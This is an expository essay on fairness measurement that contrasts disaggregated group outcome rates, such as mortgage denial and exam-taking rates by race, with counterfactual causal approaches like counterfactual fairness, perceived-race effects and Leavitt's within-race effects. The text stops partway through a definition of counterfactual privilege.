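# Measuring disparities by comparing group outcomes instead of asking counterfactual questions about race

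## What it means to compare outcomes by group

Comparing outcomes by group means recording an outcome, such as a refused loan or a finished degree, separately for each social group and then looking at the difference between the groups' rates. Data recorded this way, rather than as a single overall figure, are called disaggregated outcome data. Researchers in sociology, public health and machine learning use them to study inequality. Many of these researchers also use a quite different method, which asks what would have happened to a particular person if their race or sex had been different.

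Mortgage lending in the United States offers a large example. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, lenders must disclose what became of the applications they received, and the public files include the race and ethnicity of most applicants. García and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, analysed more than 30 million home-purchase applications from 2018 to 2024, mainly for homes that the buyers meant to live in. Two of the groups had these rates:

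| Applicants | Share of applications denied |
|---|---|
| Black | 27.2% |
| White | 12.1% |
| Difference | 15.1 percentage points |

The share denied is the number of denials divided by denials plus loans made, so withdrawn applications do not count. The unit is the application, not the household, so someone whom one lender turns down and another accepts appears in the data twice.

### Three questions about one table

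The descriptive question is what each group's denial rate is. Once someone has defined the groups and what counts as a denial, answering it takes only counting and division. The 15.1-point difference is a fact about these applications whatever caused it, even if no lender did anything wrong.

The table is much less useful than it looks for answering the causal question of whether race produced the difference. García and Garriga then compared applicants to the same lender, adjusting for the financial details in the public files, such as income and existing debt, and the gap shrank to 7.8 points. They call their breakdown of the gap descriptive, and it doesn't establish that the remainder is the effect of race. The public files omit credit scores, liquid wealth and job stability, so the remainder may reflect facts that lenders could see but researchers couldn't, different treatment of similar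 people, or both. One could also object that 7.8 points understates the effect of race, because adjusting for income removes whatever part race played in setting people's incomes.

The action question is what would change the difference. It is also about causes, but only those a person or institution could alter, such as a rule, a budget or a programme. Lenders cite too much debt relative to income as the main reason for 35 percent of denials, and denial rates rise sharply once debt payments pass half of income. A regulator might ask whether a looser limit on debt would narrow the gap. The answer depends on how the looser limit would affect Black applicants and how it would affect White applicants. The regulator does not need to know what any Black applicant's file would have looked like if that person had been White.

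### Disparity and discrimination

A disparity is a measured difference in an outcome between groups, whatever its cause. Discrimination is a kind of wrong, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) describe in *Fairness and Machine Learning* as "wrongful consideration on the basis of group membership". They add that this definition requires an account of what makes a consideration wrongful and of what it takes for a decision to be based on group membership. Measuring disparities cannot settle either question. Race, sex and religion are the usual protected attributes, meaning characteristics on which law or ethics restricts differential treatment.

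Two different lending markets could produce the same table of denial rates by race. In one, lenders apply a single rule to everybody, and Black applicants have more debt relative to their incomes for reasons that go back long before the application. In the other, the two groups have identical finances, but some loan officers refuse Black applicants whom they would otherwise have accepted. Most people would call the second market discriminatory, but they would disagree about the first because they disagree about who is responsible for the older causes of the difference in debt. García and Garriga found that Black applicants do have lower average incomes and higher debt ratios, so the real market is not purely of the second kind, though it could be a mixture of the two.

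Discrimination can also occur without a disparity. Barocas and colleagues give the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. If the women who applied to engineering schools were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates could have been a sign of discrimination.

Lily Hu's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) describes how a "disparate impact" case usually proceeds under American law. The plaintiff first presents evidence of a disparity, for example that a company's hiring test disproportionately disadvantages a racial minority. The company replies that the test serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff then looks for another test that would serve the same purpose with less disparity. Hu contrasts this with a newer approach, in which algorithmic fairness researchers ask directly whether race caused the decision.

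### Observed rates and counterfactual outcomes

Some notation makes the contrast exact. Let Y be the outcome, with Y = 1 for a denied application and Y = 0 for a granted one. E[Y | group = k] is the average of Y among the members of group k; one can read the vertical bar as "among those with". An average of ones and zeros is a share, so the disparity in the table is

$$E[Y \mid \text{group} = \text{Black}] - E[Y \mid \text{group} = \text{White}] = 0.272 - 0.121 = 0.151.$$

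Both terms are averages of the decisions lenders actually made on real applications. Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, seek to explain a difference of exactly this form, and they distinguish it from "possibly ill-defined causal effects of group membership".

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had some fact been different. Here, that fact is a person's group. If a lender refused a Black applicant, the counterfactual question is what the lender would have decided had that same applicant been White. For this application, the lender's files contain only the decision made about the applicant as he or she was. They also contain White applicants with similar finances, but those are other people. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) insist in *Counterfactual Fairness* that comparing different individuals who match on their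 recorded attributes is substantially different from comparing two versions of one individual. To answer the counterfactual question, a researcher needs an account of what else would have changed along with race, perhaps the applicant's neighbourhood, schooling or savings. Whether such questions have definite answers is disputed.

### Diagrams, models and interventions

Researchers usually give that account with a causal diagram, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A structural causal model adds equations that determine each variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the diagram.

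Barocas and colleagues suggest thinking of such a model as a computer program that generates a population, and they give an invented example. Half the people exercise, and none of them become overweight or develop heart disease. Among the other half, one in three becomes overweight and one in three develops heart disease, independently of each other. Heart disease therefore affects one in six people overall but one in three overweight people, because everyone who is overweight belongs to the half that does not exercise.

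An intervention is an action that sets a variable to a chosen value. In the model, it replaces that variable's rule with the value and leaves the other rules unchanged. If an intervention made everybody in this population overweight, the rate of heart disease would stay at one in six, because weight does not appear in the rule for heart disease. Yet the rate among people who are already overweight is one in three. The two rates differ even though they describe the same population and the data contain no errors. A group rate such as E[Y | group = k] is like the rate among people who are already overweight. It can be accurate, and useful for deciding where to send a cardiologist, without measuring the effect of anything.

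Counterfactuals require more of the model than interventions do, because they concern a particular case whose outcome is already known. Kusner and colleagues compute them in three steps, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Abduction* infers from what happened the background factors that must have caused it, or probably did. *Action* replaces the rule for the variable in question with the new value. *Prediction* runs the altered model with the same background factors.

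### Counterfactual fairness

The best-known fairness criterion built on this procedure is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed for machine learning predictions. Under this criterion, a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, point out that anyone applying it must first decide which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world.

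Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with car insurance. Aggressive driving, which the insurer cannot observe, leads to both accidents and a preference for red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than other people.

In a made-up example of the three steps, A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, U is a driver's aggressiveness, and the liking for red cars is X = A + U. For a driver in the group with X = 3, abduction gives U = 2, action sets A to 0, and prediction gives X = 2. An insurer that charges 100 for each point of X bills this driver 300 but would have billed the same driver 200 outside the group, so its pricing fails the test. An insurer that charges 100 for each point of X − A bills 200 either way and passes. The insurer that ignores race is unfair here, and the other needs to know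 race to cancel its influence on the choice of car.

The formal definition requires that, for any person with protected attribute A = a and other recorded attributes X = x,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. Ŷ is the prediction, and its subscript gives the group in which the model places the person. Everything after the bar is the same on both sides, because both sides concern the same person and the same evidence. Only the subscript changes. On the left the person's group is as it was; on the right the model sets it to a′ and recalculates whatever lies downstream of it. The formula compares probabilities because the evidence usually narrows down the background factors without fixing them.

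A simple way to meet the requirement is to predict only from variables that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly, in the diagram. The guarantee depends on the diagram being accurate. If the insurer has left out an arrow from race to a variable it uses, its prices may meet the requirement according to the diagram but actually violate it.

Demographic parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution in each group: P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1). Anyone with the predictions and the group labels can check it without a causal diagram. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) notes that counterfactual fairness does not necessarily bring fairness at the level of groups. Suppose a car insurer sets prices by age alone and charges younger drivers more, one racial group is younger, and the diagram has no arrow from race to age. Changing a driver's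 race in the model doesn't change the price, so the pricing is counterfactually fair, but it violates demographic parity because the younger group pays more on average.

Counterfactual fairness is still widely used, and researchers continue to extend it. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) considers what happens to people after the prediction. Failing to repay a loan does lasting damage to a person's credit score, so giving someone the same chance of a loan in the actual and counterfactual worlds may leave them worse off in one of them.

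### Which of the questions separate measurement answers

Measuring each group separately shows directly how their outcomes differ. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, collected data on 490 New York City public schools for the 2017–18 school year and found that 24.9 percent of Black students took a college entrance exam, compared with 32.9 percent of White students. They describe disparities of this kind as "directly measured (i.e., factual)". An earlier study of funding for the city's schools, by Kusner and colleagues (2019), relied on an estimate of how each school would have fared if its racial make-up were different. Bynum and colleagues did not need that estimate because they had the rates for each group.

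When deciding on an action, measuring each group's outcomes separately gives the gap to be closed and each group's starting point, but not the action's effect. Bynum and colleagues considered paying for calculus teachers at some of the schools, but still needed a causal model of how such a teacher changes each group's exam rate. Choosing the schools is a further problem. The advantage of measuring separately is that race, whose role as a cause is disputed, no longer has to be treated as one.

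Research on pay and health has moved in the same direction. *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024) starts from the observed gender pay gap in western Germany, using survey data from 2017. It estimates that about 71 percent of the gap would disappear if women had the same job characteristics and work experience as men of their age and education. This requires imagining women with different jobs and experience, but not imagining a woman as a man. The 71 percent is still a causal estimate, and it is wrong if the model overstates or understates how much jobs and experience affect pay. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) asks how a gap in health outcomes would change if a gap in some factor that affects them were removed. *Choosing an Optimal Method for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2021), also on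 health, starts from the observed difference between groups and warns that it is not causal without further assumptions. It does not try to measure an effect of race or gender, on the ground that policy could not modify either.

Measuring outcomes separately by group does not by itself answer the causal question, and finer data of the same kind generally will not either. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call discrimination "unresolved" when a protected attribute influences a prediction other than through factors that people accept as legitimate, such as an applicant's choice of department. They prove that no test using only the observed distribution of attributes, features and outcomes can determine in general whether unresolved discrimination is present, because a causal structure with it and one without it can generate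 identical data. Extra assumptions about how the data arose can sometimes distinguish the two.

An experiment is another way to get causal evidence. Hu describes the best-known one, in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that were identical except for names that readers would associate with Black or White applicants. Employers called back the two sets at different rates. The experimenters varied the name and, through it, the employer's perception of race, which is much less than varying a person's race.

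## Why counterfactuals about race and sex are disputed

An experimenter can assign a drug to half the patients in a trial but cannot assign a different race to half the applicants for a job. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland concluded from this that race is not a cause in the sense that experiments can test. He argued that an attribute can change only if the person changes and stops being the same unit, so a statement about the "effect" of race describes only an association across a population. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, quotes the passage and notes that most objections to treating race as a cause have taken this form. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, credit the view's slogan, "no causation without manipulation", to Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin.

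Holland worked with potential outcomes. In this framework the effect of a drug on one patient is

$$Y(1) - Y(0),$$

where Y(1) is the patient's outcome with the drug and Y(0) the same patient's outcome without it. Nobody observes both. If chance decides who gets the drug, though, the patients who went without it show what would have happened, on average, to those who took it. With a drug, everyone understands what the missing outcome would be an outcome of. "This applicant, had she been White" picks out no particular alternative until someone describes one.

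Judea Pearl and others reply that something can be a cause even if people cannot manipulate it. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, gives the example of smoking. No ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but it is clear what the experiment would look like. Weinberger thinks the requirement is instead that race can vary while a person's other properties stay the same. If changing someone's race meant changing everything about her, nobody could tell whether her race had caused an outcome or was merely evidence that it would happen.

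This condition is hard to meet for race because so much about a person comes after it. In a diagram that Weinberger discusses, race affects hiring by two routes. Earlier discrimination may have kept an applicant from gaining qualifications, and the employer may also react to her race directly. As an invented example, suppose each year of experience adds 5 points to the chance of an interview, earlier discrimination has left Black applicants with two fewer years of experience each, and the employer's direct reaction to race lowers their chance by another 3 points. The effect of race is 3 points if experience is held fixed and 13 points if experience changes along with race. Adjusting for income in the mortgage data raised the same difficulty, as does adjusting for address or schooling.

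The timing of the imagined change also matters. Weinberger discusses a thought experiment in which someone alters a fetus's genes so that the child grows up as a member of another race. That child would have led a different life and might never have applied for the same job, so the experiment would be useless for determining whether the actual applicant's rejection was discriminatory.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

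The most popular reply to Holland, which Rubin himself proposed with James Greiner in 2011, is to imagine changing how an employer or official perceives an applicant's race while the applicant stays the same. The unit is the person deciding, and the treatment is their perception of the applicant's race, starting when they first perceive it. An official who takes an arrestee to be Black could easily have taken the same arrestee to be White. Anything that happened before that first perception, including any earlier discrimination, counts as background.

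Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, ask what such a perception contains. In their main example a prosecutor reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. Researchers usually write the average effect of perceived race as

$$E[Y(D = b, X = x) - Y(D = w, X = x)],$$

where Y is the charging decision, D is the race the prosecutor perceives (b for Black, w for White), and X is everything else in the file, such as the number of prior arrests. The notation treats D and X as separate things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that for the prosecutor they are not separate, because perceiving race brings with it beliefs about how Black and White people live and how often the police arrest them.

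If two files both list no prior arrests, a prosecutor with those beliefs will find the clean record unexpected for the Black arrestee and ordinary for the White one. If both arrests took place in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn, the prosecutor will instead find the White arrestee surprising. Matching the files on one fact therefore makes the arrestees differ in how unusual they seem to the prosecutor. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite psychology experiments consistent with this, in which people more readily described a push as violent when they took the person pushing to be Black, and more often classified someone in high-status clothes as White.

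They also describe an anthropologist studying a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman muttering and waving a stick, sometimes in a pointed hat and sometimes not, and records whether they scream. If the hat conveys only that the woman weighs less than a duck, which is the local test for being a witch, both audiences watched the same act. If it conveys occult powers, the audience that saw the hat watched a witch cast a spell, while the other watched a woman talk to herself. The anthropologist cannot say what her experiment compared until she knows what the hat means to the people watching.

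The comparison is still possible, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they do not think tests of discrimination are misguided. They object to the step from "perceived race had this effect" to "there was this much discrimination". Suppose a study found that prosecutors charge White arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same number of prior arrests. Some people would call this discrimination against White people, but those who think a prosecutor may fairly discount a record that heavy policing produced would not. Both sides can accept the same average effect from the formula while disagreeing about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment.

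Weinberger objects that perceived race cannot simply replace race in the hiring diagram. This employer's perception did not affect the applicant's qualifications, which she acquired years earlier, so the perception-based definition covers only the direct route.

### Parts of race and signals of race

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 that researchers think of race as a "bundle of sticks", with some elements easier to change than others. Any one study manipulates only a few elements, so it doesn't have to change race as a whole, but it measures only the effects of those elements. People who disagree about what is in the bundle will therefore disagree about which studies are about race at all. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, report that the philosopher Charles Mills named seven criteria by which people assign race, including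 ancestry, public awareness of that ancestry, culture and self-identification. Others also count housing and employment conditions. The same person may also belong to different racial categories in different places.

Weinberger objects that treating race as a bundle does not explain why experimenters choose the names they do. Before creating their fictitious résumés, Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed people about how they perceived various names. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American but which respondents did not perceive that way. Weinberger argues that a name is a signal of race, not a part of it. The experimenter changes the signal from what it would be for a Black applicant to what it would be for a White one and records the effect on the outcome, while the applicant's race stays the same.

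Weinberger compares this to the art market. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The test works even though the value of authenticity is a social creation.

Weinberger uses a play to illustrate how a counterfactual about sex can fail. After the 2016 American presidential election, some academics restaged a debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump with actors of the opposite sex, who copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many people in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than they had liked the original. This reaction does not rule out that voters had held Clinton's sex against her, because people read a smile differently in a man and in a woman, and spectators wondered why this man was smiling so much. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, and changed his tone and posture too. If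 every gesture is a signal of sex, the list of things to change has no end, so no definite experiment corresponds to the question.

This test can be applied to other cases. A written application contains few signals of race, and an experimenter can list them. An interview contains many more, and a whole career contains even more than an interview.

### The modularity objection, step by step

In their 2020 paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticize causal diagrams themselves. Their main example is graduate admissions, where a standard diagram has arrows from sex to choice of department, from department to admission, and from sex directly to admission. In the following illustration, which uses invented numbers, applicants choose between mathematics and history.

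| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share applying to mathematics | 80% | 20% |
| Admission rate in mathematics | 60% | 55% |
| Admission rate in history | 30% | 30% |
| Overall admission rate | 54% | 35% |

The argument runs as follows.

1. The diagram stands for two rules. With S for sex, D for department and A for admission, they are D = f(S) and A = g(S, D).
2. To ask what would happen if women applied to mathematics as often as men, the modeller replaces the first rule and keeps the second. Women's overall admission rate becomes 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 30 = 50 percent.
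3. That answer assumes that the 55 and the 30 carry over unchanged into the new situation. *Modularity* is the general form of this assumption: one can alter any rule in the model and leave every other rule as it was.
4. The second rule describes how committees respond to women as women now are in this society. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, part of what it means to be a woman in this society is that people associate her with history and not with mathematics. That association is a constitutive feature, meaning one that is part of what membership in the category is and not an effect of membership.
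5. Replacing the first rule therefore changes the category that the second rule is about. Nothing in the data shows how committees would treat women in a world where mathematics was no longer a male subject, so the 50 percent has no support.

The "direct effect" of sex has the same problem. In mathematics it appears to be 5 points. If the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means to the committee, those 5 points still include the influence of department, which a modeller would say had been removed.

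The argument depends most on step 4, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend with an analogy to religion. A diagram might have an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". Modularity would then imply that every Catholic could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue while "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects. That seems absurd, because Mass is part of what Catholicism is. A cause comes before its effect, as a thrown rock comes before a broken window, but a constitutive feature does not come before or after the thing it helps to make up. August, for example, is part of summer in the northern hemisphere and does not cause it. They grant that a Catholic who has not been to Mass since she was six is still a Catholic, but her absence does not make Mass and Catholicism separate things.

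The argument seems to me to combine two worries that have different consequences. The first is that committees may treat women differently once many more women apply to mathematics. This is an ordinary causal possibility, and a modeller could represent it by adding the share of female applicants to the second rule, although present-day data may be of little help in estimating its effect. It is a much bigger problem for predictions about sweeping changes than for a question about one application, since changing the sex on a single form doesn't change the overall pattern of applications. The second worry is that sex and its social meaning are not two separate things, and adding variables to the model would not resolve it.

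### Putting race and its parts in separate models

Mossé and colleagues accept that race is a social construction but still think it can be a cause. They suspect that the modularity argument relies on a hidden assumption that race and its constituents must appear together in one model.

Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. A detailed model of the bird has a variable for the exact shade, such as crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise. A coarser model has only red and blue. An *alignment* is a rule that assigns each detailed value to a coarse one, so crimson and scarlet both go to red. The alignment is *causally consistent* if changing crimson to cyan in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then changing red to blue. This holds for the bird. Redness can still be the reason the bird pecks, even though nobody can change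 an object from red to blue without also changing its shade.

This proposal places race in the coarse model and names, schooling, appearance, ancestry and social position in the detailed one. Modularity has to hold within each model but not between them. Intervening on race means changing enough of the detailed attributes that the alignment between the two models gives a different race.

The proposal removes the logical obstacle, but the facts determine whether "the effect of race" has a single value. The alignment may assign a different race to a résumé if the name changes from Greg to Jamal, or if the university changes from Harvard to Howard, which is historically Black. If the first change lowers the applicant's score by 3 points and the second lowers it by 8, the alignment is not consistent, and the size of the effect depends on how one weights the two changes. Mossé and colleagues leave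 open whether any plausible alignment for race is consistent enough across different settings. They add that choosing which contrast to test is still a normative decision.

They are also unpersuaded by the earlier replies. They argue that if race is a social construction, so is the perception of race, and the same problem arises for perception. Weinberger's approach works only if names, universities and social position are all signals of race rather than parts of it. Race would then be little more than appearance and ancestry, a view that people who raise the modularity objection reject.

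### Whether an effect of race would be discrimination

Kohler-Hausmann's own objection would stand even if every effect of race were well defined. She argues that discrimination is a *thick ethical concept*, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for concepts that both describe and judge, such as cowardice. Applying one requires knowing how a society works and having a view about what is wrong with it. In her account, an act is discriminatory when it draws on or helps sustain the social meaning of a category in a morally objectionable way. A treatment effect has no moral content, so it can't be the same thing as discrimination.

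Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe an admissions officer who rejects everyone with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The earlobes make the difference to the outcome on any counterfactual test. The officer is behaving irrationally and unfairly, but attached earlobes mark no social group, and few people would want a law against earlobe discrimination. If people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics and into worse jobs, the earlobes would mark a social group, and more people would want such a law.

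This shows that a counterfactual difference is not enough for discrimination, but not that the difference is irrelevant. Weinberger points out that a person's claim to have suffered racial discrimination would be much weaker if she would have been treated the same whatever her race. Weinberger also notes that a discrimination law has to separate rejections based on race from rejections based on simple dislike. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that experiments with fictitious applicants can produce evidence of discrimination, but she thinks they do so because most people already believe that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment.

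Moral and legal judgement is also needed earlier, to choose the counterfactual. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2020, an employer had fired a gay man for his sexual orientation. As Mossé and colleagues relate, the majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired, and concluded that his sex had made the difference. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired, and concluded that his sex had made no difference. Both comparisons change the employee's sex and are clear enough to answer, but the justices disagreed about what should stay the same.

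Kasirzadeh and Smart generalise the point in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, using the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." On one standard philosophical account, this is true if Nora is admitted in the possible worlds most like ours in which she is not Latina. The closest such world might be one in which only her ethnicity differs, or one in which her family's history and her schools differ too. The philosopher David Lewis gave rules for ranking worlds, such as avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, but it is hard to see how they would decide between these two. With a causal model, the person who draws the diagram still has to make that choice.

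Kasirzadeh and Smart also suggest that counterfactual fairness may fit only a biological view of race. Sceptics deny that races exist, so on their view there is nothing to vary. Constructionists hold that history and power created racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that one can vary such a category separately from its social purpose. This inference is hasty, since Mossé and colleagues start from social construction and still define an intervention. The point about Nora is harder to answer, but it is a reason to spell out the comparison rather than abandon it. Kasirzadeh and Smart themselves end with a list of questions to answer before using such a counterfactual, including what race is supposed to be, what makes two worlds similar, and who might be harmed by the choice.

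### Leavitt's family of effects

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that the two main camps mistakenly assume that a causal effect of race requires holding everything else equal. Sen and Wasow accept this assumption and study one cue at a time. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept it, but conclude that the resulting contrast leaves out most of what race is.

The running example is again a prosecutor with an arrest file. Let z be 1 if the file describes a Black arrestee and 0 if it describes a White one, and let v be the rest of the file, here the place of arrest and the prior record. Write y_i(z, v) for the decision that prosecutor i would make on that file. An effect of race is then any difference of the form

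$$y_i(1, v) - y_i(0, v').$$

The same prosecutor appears on both sides, so this is a causal contrast rather than a comparison of what happened to different people handled by different prosecutors. But the profiles v and v′ need not match. One can compare a Black and a White arrestee both picked up in Brownsville, or a Black arrestee in Brownsville with a White arrestee on the rich and mostly White Upper East Side. On this view, membership in a racial category rests on actual or presumed descent, so Leavitt can pair any race with any profile, including unusual pairings such as a White arrestee in Brownsville.

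To get from single contrasts to one number, a researcher averages over the N prosecutors and over the possible profiles. The *all-else-equal effect* uses one set of weights, ρ, for both races:

$$\text{AEE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{v}\,[\,y_i(1,v) - y_i(0,v)\,]\,\rho(v).$$

The *within-race effect* gives each race its own weights, q₁ and q₀, which can be the shares of Black and of White arrestees who have each profile:

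$$\text{AEWR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Big[\sum_{v} y_i(1,v)\,q_1(v) - \sum_{v} y_i(0,v)\,q_0(v)\Big].$$

Suppose prosecutors charge 70 percent of people arrested in Brownsville and 40 percent of people arrested on the Upper East Side, whatever their race. Suppose also that 90 percent of Black arrestees and 10 percent of White arrestees are arrested in Brownsville, and the rest on the Upper East Side. The all-else-equal effect is zero, because race makes no difference to charging within either neighbourhood. The within-race effect is 24 points, because prosecutors charge 67 percent of Black arrestees (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40) and 43 percent of White arrestees (0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 40). Mixed effects, which hold some characteristics equal and let others vary, lie between the two. A researcher could hold the prior record equal and let the neighbourhood vary or, in a study of police use of force, hold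 equal whether a civilian carried a weapon and let clothing vary.

Leavitt separates two conditions that researchers often merge when they defend the all-else-equal design as the only one that avoids confounding. The first is that every prosecutor has the same chance of receiving each file, so that harsh prosecutors do not see more of the Black arrestees. The second is that race is unrelated to the rest of the file. Only the first is needed for an unbiased estimate, provided that every profile given nonzero weight has a chance of appearing. If the researcher takes the weights from the design, the second determines only which effect is estimated.

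So the researcher has to choose, and Leavitt offers grounds for choosing without ranking them. Someone who thinks a racial category is only membership has reason to hold all else equal, while someone who thinks it includes the traits that go with it has reason to let those traits vary. The second person may still hold a trait fixed to study a mechanism, or because the trait justifies different treatment. When two groups' profiles barely overlap, the researcher also faces a practical trade-off, because a single set of weights must either cover only a small part of each group or give weight to kinds of people who hardly exist.

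Leavitt then reanalyses an experiment by Zárate and colleagues (2024), in which Hispanic adults in the United States listened to a campaign speech. The candidate was either Josh Martin, described as White, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. Listeners rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1. Leavitt based the weights on the accents of 49 Anglo and 77 Hispanic candidates for the US House who had run Spanish-language advertisements between 2010 and 2018.

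| Candidate | Rating, American accent | Rating, native accent | Real candidates with American accent | Real candidates with native accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 | 96% | 4% |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 | 17% | 83% |

With common weights of 0.48 and 0.52 on the two accents, the all-else-equal effect of a Hispanic candidate is 0.48 × (0.49 − 0.49) + 0.52 × (0.62 − 0.63), or about −0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.03. The within-race effect, which uses different accent weights for each ethnicity, is (0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62) − (0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63), or 0.10, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.15. The same listeners' ratings therefore show a preference for candidates of their own ethnicity under the within-race effect but not under the all-else-equal effect.

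A sceptic will say that the 0.10 measures a preference for an accent. Listeners liked native Spanish just as much from Josh Martin, and the Hispanic candidate comes out ahead only because real Hispanic candidates usually speak that way. Leavitt answers that if speaking native Spanish is part of being a Hispanic candidate, then a reward for the accent is part of the reward for the category. The ratings are consistent with both descriptions. The null result is also limited because both estimates leave out the English speeches. With those speeches, Zárate and colleagues did find that listeners preferred the Hispanic candidate.

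Leavitt also analyzes the experiment by perceived race, which the listeners had reported. This analysis concerns listeners whose perception of the candidate would follow the name and label, and the researcher cannot choose what else changes in their minds. When the candidate spoke English, perceiving him as Hispanic raised these listeners' ratings by 0.14. In both Spanish conditions, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Listeners were also more likely to take the Anglo candidate for Hispanic when he spoke native Spanish (35 percent) than when he spoke English (8 percent). This supports Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim that people do not perceive race first and everything else afterwards.

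### Unclear questions and competing effects

Some counterfactuals about race are too unclear to answer. For example, we can't say whether a lender that refused a Black woman a mortgage would have accepted her if she had been White all her life, because what that other life would have been like is unspecified. Counterfactual fairness requires answering questions like this whenever a model has many variables downstream of race. The red car example was easy because race affected only one thing in it, a taste in cars.

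Would the same loan officer have refused the same file if it had recorded a different race? That question is clear, and most of the critics could accept it, but they would dispute what the answer showed. One issue is whether to hold the applicant's neighbourhood fixed or treat it as part of what the officer reacted to. More data on loan decisions won't settle that, because it depends on what race is and on what lenders owe to applicants. I think most of the dispute, at least about single decisions, is over what the answer shows rather than whether the question is clear.

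The coherence of these effects is still disputed. Leavitt's effects require a way to say who is Black or White without mentioning the traits that vary. If social position is part of what makes someone Black, as some philosophers hold, certain combinations of race and profile may describe nobody, and effects that give weight to those combinations are undefined.

The within-race effect is also closer to an ordinary group comparison than readers might expect from the word "effect." If a court assigned cases to prosecutors at random, the difference between the charging rates of Black and White arrestees would estimate it, with each group's actual files as the weights. This estimate would not require imagining any arrestee as a member of another race, but it would not show why the two groups' files differed, and courts seldom assign cases at random.

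## What measuring each group separately assumes instead

A comparison of two groups' outcomes uses race for one purpose, to decide which people to count together. Bynum and colleagues built their 2021 study of New York schools on this. A causal diagram usually treats race as an attribute of each person, with arrows leading out of it. They instead treat a social category as a partition, which is a sorting of people into groups that do not overlap and together include everyone. If I is the set of all the people and S₁ to Sᵣ are the groups, a partition satisfies

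$$S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_r = I, \qquad S_j \cap S_k = \varnothing \ \text{ whenever } j \neq k.$$

These conditions assume nothing about the category except that it consists of a group of people, who may or may not share any attribute. Race could be a physical fact, a product of history, or a label with no meaning of its own, and the rates would be calculated the same way. People who disagree about what race is can therefore agree on the rates, as long as they agree on who goes in which group.

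Mossé and colleagues, who still treat race as a cause, also have to assume that different ways of changing someone's race would have roughly the same effect. Measuring each group separately only requires assigning each existing person to a group.

Researchers can also combine partitions, for example by crossing race with income bracket to get smaller groups. Crossing two variables this way doesn't require assuming that one causes the other. A causal diagram would need an arrow between race and family economic history, and neither direction is right if that history is part of what race is.

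### Two formulas for the same schools

Kusner and colleagues introduced a measure called counterfactual privilege in *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impacts* (2019). Their example also concerns paying for calculus teachers at some New York schools. Let Y⁽ⁱ⁾ be the share of students at school i who take a college entrance exam, r⁽ⁱ⁾ the school's racial composition, and z the list of schools that receive a teacher. Let x⁽ⁱ⁾ be what the data record about the school, including its composition, its counsellors and its advanced courses. The counterfactual privilege of school i, compared with some other composition r′, is

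$$c_{i,r'} = E[\,Y^{(i)}(r^{(i)}, z) \mid x^{(i)}\,] - E[\,Y^{(i)}(r', z) \mid x^{(i)}\,].$$

The first term is the expected exam-taking rate at the school as it is, with the new teachers. The second is the expected rate at the same school, with the same teachers, if its racial composition had been r′. Kusner and colleagues choose schools to increase exam-taking as much as possible overall, while keeping every school's privilege below a set limit.

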